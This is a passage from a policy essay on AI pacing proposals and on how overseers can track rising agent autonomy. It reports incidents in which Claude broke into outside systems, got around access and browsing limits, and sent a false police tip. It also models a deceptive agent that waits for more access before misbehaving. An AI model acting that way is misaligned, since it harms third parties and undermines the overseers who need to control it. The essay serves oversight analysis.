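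Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the details.

- Loss doesn't register what a model learns after pretraining, in *reinforcement learning*, where it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger model.
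- A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. This would cost it almost nothing.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers held back by such a limit could also use the time to find better training methods.

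Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems that Pachocki himself had named, including the difficulty of comparing companies and progress made outside pretraining. They agree with Kaplan that a company could game the measure. For example, a model that had never learned to use the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. But they consider a numerical measure harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe, and they would use perplexity limits alongside other rules.

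Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held at the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the ratio would hold, because a cap would push companies to work harder on everything else. Still, halving the pace for a year would gain six months, more than the modelled effect of a 60-day wait, so Kaplan's objections are reasons to add measures rather than drop the cap. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

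### Asking for the means to slow down

Many people who build these systems want a common rule but don't think the tools for one exist yet. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that now has 1,386 signatures. They say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development.

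The letter matters as evidence that the competitive pressure is real, because its signers take part in the race and many have a financial interest in it. It does not delay anything or commit any company to anything. One signer warned that pacing would work only if it were international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

Their employers have since said similar things. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's September call within a day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips they all need, had dissented two days earlier. If the companies are hurrying mainly because of each other, this much agreement should make a common rule easier to pass, although executives risk very little by supporting a rule that doesn't exist yet.

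### Rules already in place

The United States has several rules that cover more than one AI developer, but most concern disclosure and audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these deadlines affects how soon a company may train or use a stronger model.

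Three states have gone further than voluntary commitments. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, describes the main requirements.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
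- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 too. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), explains that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These laws let each developer decide what its framework promises, and they set no minimum wait or limit on capability. They do make the promises easier to monitor, because companies must publish their frameworks and employees who report problems have some protection. The fines are unlikely to deter a company in a hurry. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

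The government has held models back, but without a general rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model at the government's request. Parekh describes the government as pulling Anthropic's best models off the market and then "gating OpenAI's too".

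The withdrawal shows that the government can act within days when it wants to, so law is not always too slow. But it applied to one company at a time and gave neither Anthropic nor its rivals a pace they could plan around. Officials could also lift it as quickly as they had imposed it. Amodei's proposal for a power to block models includes a defined administrative process to avoid, in his words as quoted by Lifland, "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

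This table compares the rules and proposals.

| Rule | What it delays | Whom it binds | Who can lift it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | One training run, by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic | Lost trust |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of new models to improve later ones | Anthropic | Anthropic | Lost trust |
| Amodei's 60–90-day wait (proposed) | The same, for much stronger models | Frontier developers under US law | Congress | For Congress to decide |
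| OpenAI's limits (proposed) | Models above an agreed capability | Companies that agree | Those companies, after showing safeguards | None named |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Six companies | The companies and the White House | Lost trust, since it is voluntary |
| State laws | Nothing | Large developers | State legislatures, or Congress by overriding them | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |
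| Commerce Department order | Use of two models, for about three weeks | Anthropic | The department | Penalties under export law |

No rule in force sets a pace for several developers at once. The two rules that would are proposals, and OpenAI's still doesn't specify a number.

Congress may take up the question soon. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and their leaders want a bill. They may face resistance from the White House.

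### Who gains from a common rule

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that established companies shape to protect themselves from competition. The worry is reasonable because a company as large as Anthropic can pay for audits and accommodate outside evaluators much more easily than a start-up can. A limit on the most capable models could also preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it takes effect.

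Other parts of the plan don't fit the accusation. The waiting period would mainly affect the leading developers, since they train the models that are much stronger than earlier ones. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits over harm. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. Congress could also limit the burden on newcomers by exempting small firms, as New York does.

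Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much. They may have thought it would never become law or would hurt rivals more, or the price may have risen for another reason.

### China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so it could replace one rival with another. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 60-day wait delays American progress by about four months and China doesn't slow down, the wait uses up between a third and two thirds of that lead. The comparison is rough, because the four months come from a model of future progress and the lead describes AI systems that already exist.

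Amodei thinks the United States can accept this because, in Mowshowitz's summary, it has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on exports to China while pursuing cooperation on safety. He rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Lifland instead concludes from the same short lead that a deal with China is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and the American lead is nowhere near that long. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. Under this plan, if China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without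 losing. In July the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The disagreement is mostly about how much time safety research needs. If a few extra months would be enough, an American law could provide them without the US losing its lead. If the research needs years, the law alone can't provide them, and much of its value would come from making an agreement with China more likely.

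### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A common rule weakens the case for jumping only if each company believes that the others are following it. Compliance is hard to verify for the rules that would matter most. To check a 14-day wait, somebody has to know when a model finished training and which model the researchers used on each of the following days. Outsiders can't see either, so a company could ignore the wait and secretly gain a lead.

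Evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees could check both. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators. He says Anthropic has already begun working with some and that the White House Accord encourages similar steps across the industry. Checking a perplexity limit would be less intrusive, since an inspector could run each model on the same hidden text. But the inspector would also have to find out whether the company had trained the model to do badly on it.

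None of this yet applies to China. Amodei welcomes a new hotline that lets the two governments report AI incidents to each other. It could help in an emergency, but neither side can use it to check whether the other has slowed down.

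## Check whether autonomy is rising faster than planned

A developer can widen its system's autonomy without telling anyone, and sometimes without deciding to. An engineer may give the system a password temporarily and never revoke it, or a new version of a product may require approval less often. In the trust game, the stakes are a single number, so a jump is easy to see, but an AI system's autonomy depends on what it may do alone, what it can reach, how long it runs before anyone checks it, and how carefully they check. Any of these can change while the published policy stays the same.

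### Keep a record of every step

An overseer, such as a board member or an outside auditor, can notice this by keeping a record with one entry for each increase in autonomy. Each entry should cover:

- what the system may now do without a person's approval
- which data, servers and accounts it can reach
- what evidence allowed the increase
- how long that evidence took to gather
- which exceptions people have made since the last increase

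It is better to take the access and the exceptions from computer logs than from managers' memories, since people forget small favours.

In a hypothetical example, a firm that sells concert tickets online uses an AI agent to maintain its website. The firm's plan requires eight weeks of evidence and 400 checked changes before each increase in the agent's autonomy, with no exceptions.

| Date | What the agent may do alone | Access | Evidence | Weeks to gather | Exceptions |
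|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 5 | Suggest changes | A copy of the code | The supplier's own tests | – | – |
| March 2 | Edit code, which an engineer reads before release | Test servers | 400 changes checked, no serious fault | 8 | 0 |
| April 6 | Release small changes | The live website | 240 changes checked, no serious fault | 5 | 3 |
| April 20 | Release any change | The live website and customer records | 75 of 150 changes checked, no serious fault | 2 | 9 |

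Under the plan, the agent would get access to the customer records on June 22 at the earliest. It got access nine weeks sooner, although nobody announced a change of plan.

Each entry looks reassuring by itself because the engineers found no serious fault. But if they check n changes and find nothing wrong, they can rule out only a fault rate above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Before opening the test servers to the agent, the firm could rule out a rate above 1 in 133. Before opening the customer records, where a fault would do far more harm, it could rule out only a rate above 1 in 25. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whatever its access, so it works for honest mistakes but not for an agent that is waiting for more access before it misbehaves.

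On nine nights in April, engineers made an exception and let the agent into the customer records to fix something urgent. The agent's autonomy therefore jumped during the two weeks before April 20, and the firm's decision only made the increase permanent.

Even rare exceptions matter. In the trust game, a bad agent needs high stakes only once, so a single night at full stakes is worth as much to him as a promotion. In the running example, a bad agent at half stakes waits if he expects more than a 5% monthly chance of a jump in stakes, even a temporary one. At quarter stakes, a 1.7% chance is enough to make him wait.

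### How much freedom users give

Anthropic measured how often people let Claude Code, its coding agent, act without approval. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints the study, which covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before every action unless the user changed the settings. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

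Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as trust building steadily, but acknowledges that users may just be setting up the product the way they like it. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, since those who disliked the agent's work probably stopped before then. So we can't conclude that a typical new user would become twice as trusting.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This can be a good way to supervise, but it relies on the person noticing a problem while the agent is still working.

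The agent's longest runs also got longer, although a typical run lasted about 45 seconds throughout the study. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. An overseer should look at these extremes, not only the typical run, because a bad agent may need only one long run to do harm. The increase was smooth across model releases, so an overseer who checked autonomy only when a new model came out would have missed most of it.

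Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which the agent works without asking the user about each step, the default on most of its subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests, and auto mode did at least as well as user review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

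If the new mode catches more harmful actions than tired users do, it is a good change, because it gives the agent more freedom and improves detection. But we can't tell from a 97% approval rate how tired the users were, since most of the requests were probably safe. Planting harmful requests, like the fake thefts suggested earlier, would be a better test of both the users and the new mode.

The change also makes the old measure unreliable. Turning approvals off was some sign of trust when users had to do it themselves, but now someone who has never opened the settings gives the agent the same freedom.

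Most of this freedom concerns how to do a task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A record should list these two kinds of decisions separately, because an agent that starts choosing its own tasks has gained a lot of autonomy even if its access stays the same.

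### What developers measure

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The share grew by an average of more than 70% a month. If it were a fair measure of the stakes, they would be rising far too fast to expose most bad types. The speed limit in the trust game is always below the discount rate, so only an agent who valued next month's payoff at less than 58% of today's would betray early.

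It is only a rough measure, though, because Claude led this work under human supervision, and leading a small experiment on an isolated computer gives it little chance to do harm. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. An overseer would want to know which systems Claude could reach while it led the work, and how much of the work a person checked before it took effect.

Google DeepMind's published figure sounds much more cautious. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But a person who rewrites half a change counts the same as one who adds a sentence of instructions, and a small correction counts as much as a change to a security system.

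We can't tell from the 12% and the 26% which company gives its models more freedom. Anthropic's figure covers research work that Claude led with people supervising, while Google DeepMind's covers code changes in which people had no part, so the same company could report both numbers in the same month.

The amount of code that engineers produce can reveal a change in supervision that neither percentage shows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If they spend as long reading code as they used to, each line now gets an eighth of the attention. Review could become much weaker even if the rule that a person must review every change stayed the same.

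A rise in code output doesn't mean an equal rise in research speed, either. A reader of a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa described a simple case in which engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. Even if coding became instant, their output could only double. An eightfold rise in code suggests that engineers now write much more code for each hour of other work, perhaps to try ideas they would once have skipped.

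### An outside check and its limits

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). In the private version that METR read, the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

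Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. The disagreement about acceleration mattered because Anthropic's threshold is an early warning, and "not yet a factor of two" sounds further from the threshold than "about two".

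The larger investigation ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it and interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The investigators saw training data, staffing figures and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

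Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Their main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, but its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is much less certain.

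The benefit of inside access to a company is clearest for models it hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The newer internal models make that hard to believe. Brinsa adds that one of the most useful dates in the assessment was the day each model became available to most employees. A record of autonomy should include that date, because a model can do important work inside a company months before its release, or even if it is never released.

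Readers can't check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic could also decline requests for data, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

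Still, this was more access than METR had when it reviewed another section of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it didn't use it or redact anything. METR (2026) had also reviewed the February report and found that it didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too vague. To its credit, Anthropic has kept inviting reviewers who criticise it.

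The investigation measured speed, which is only indirect evidence about autonomy. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described early signs of this. But people who work faster have less time to supervise each decision. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster they may be working. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power for training, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' work and computing power for testing ideas. If these two inputs matter equally, work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to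 find.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelve, in informal emoji polls that METR considered very loose evidence. Both figures are shaky, but if a researcher now does ten days' work in one, a weekly meeting about what the models may do covers ten weeks' worth of decisions.

The outside check also took time, as METR published its correction about twelve weeks after the August report and five days before Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. An overseer who waits for published reviews will often learn about a jump after it has happened. METR reviews more than one company, and in October it also described gaps in how OpenAI monitors its AI agents.

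### A step back in October

Developers sometimes reduce autonomy as well. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

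One form was a police tip line. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the tip about an unsolved murder arrived on July 18 and that Anthropic found out more than two months later. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent the tip.

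A more serious incident took longer to find. On July 30 Anthropic had disclosed three cases of Claude breaking into other organizations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. The company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some of the transcripts in which Claude had internet access. In August, staff came across these while collecting material for METR and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic took about seven months to find this break-in, and found it partly because it was preparing for an outside check. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

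In all four break-ins, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup connected it to the open internet. A record of Claude's access based on the testers' intentions would have been wrong. An overseer therefore has to test what the system can reach, for instance by trying to contact an outside website from inside the environment.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem with access it gave on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 model went beyond the task in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in such tests.

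Anthropic's full suspension came ten weeks after its first disclosure, alongside a report on actions that it considered much less severe than the break-ins. The suspension therefore probably came because the problem kept appearing in new places, including government sites, and repairing one faulty setup was no longer enough, rather than because of the severity of a single case. The company had been making other repairs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a model in real time, ends the task and alerts a person when the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access.

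The suspension was a sensible response, but it covered only internal evaluations. Claude can still do harm where staff and customers give it access to real systems. A plan for rising autonomy should specify in advance which events will lead to a reduction in autonomy, by how much, and what evidence will justify restoring it. Otherwise people will have to decide this while embarrassed by an incident or impatient to resume work.

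The actions look more like a careless supplier's mistakes than a patient bad agent's betrayal, so they are weak evidence about whether Claude would wait for higher stakes. They are more useful for judging how quickly firms detect incidents. If a firm takes ten weeks to find half of its incidents, then by the end of an eight-week evidence period it will have found fewer than half of those from even the first day. The ticket firm's last evidence period lasted only two weeks, so finding no incidents in that time would be almost no evidence that none had occurred.

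### Warning signs

Any of these can have an innocent explanation, so an overseer should ask for it before concluding that the schedule has failed.

- Evidence periods get shorter. The developer may be gathering the same amount of evidence faster, which is fine for catching common mistakes. It doesn't help with incidents that take months to surface, or with an agent that is waiting for more access.
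- Somebody redefines a threshold shortly before the decision that depends on it, as Anthropic did twice in the months before it declared its threshold for AI research met. The overseer should apply the old definition as well and ask what it would have required. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that developers must sometimes loosen rules, but wants a much higher bar when they do it in response to a pending event.
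- Exceptions become routine. If staff make the same exception three times, the overseer should record it as an increase in autonomy and ask for the evidence that an increase would normally need.
- People treat good results as proof that the system is a good type. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic described a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This is a claim about how well they can do the work. A bad agent that was waiting for wider access would do the work just as well.
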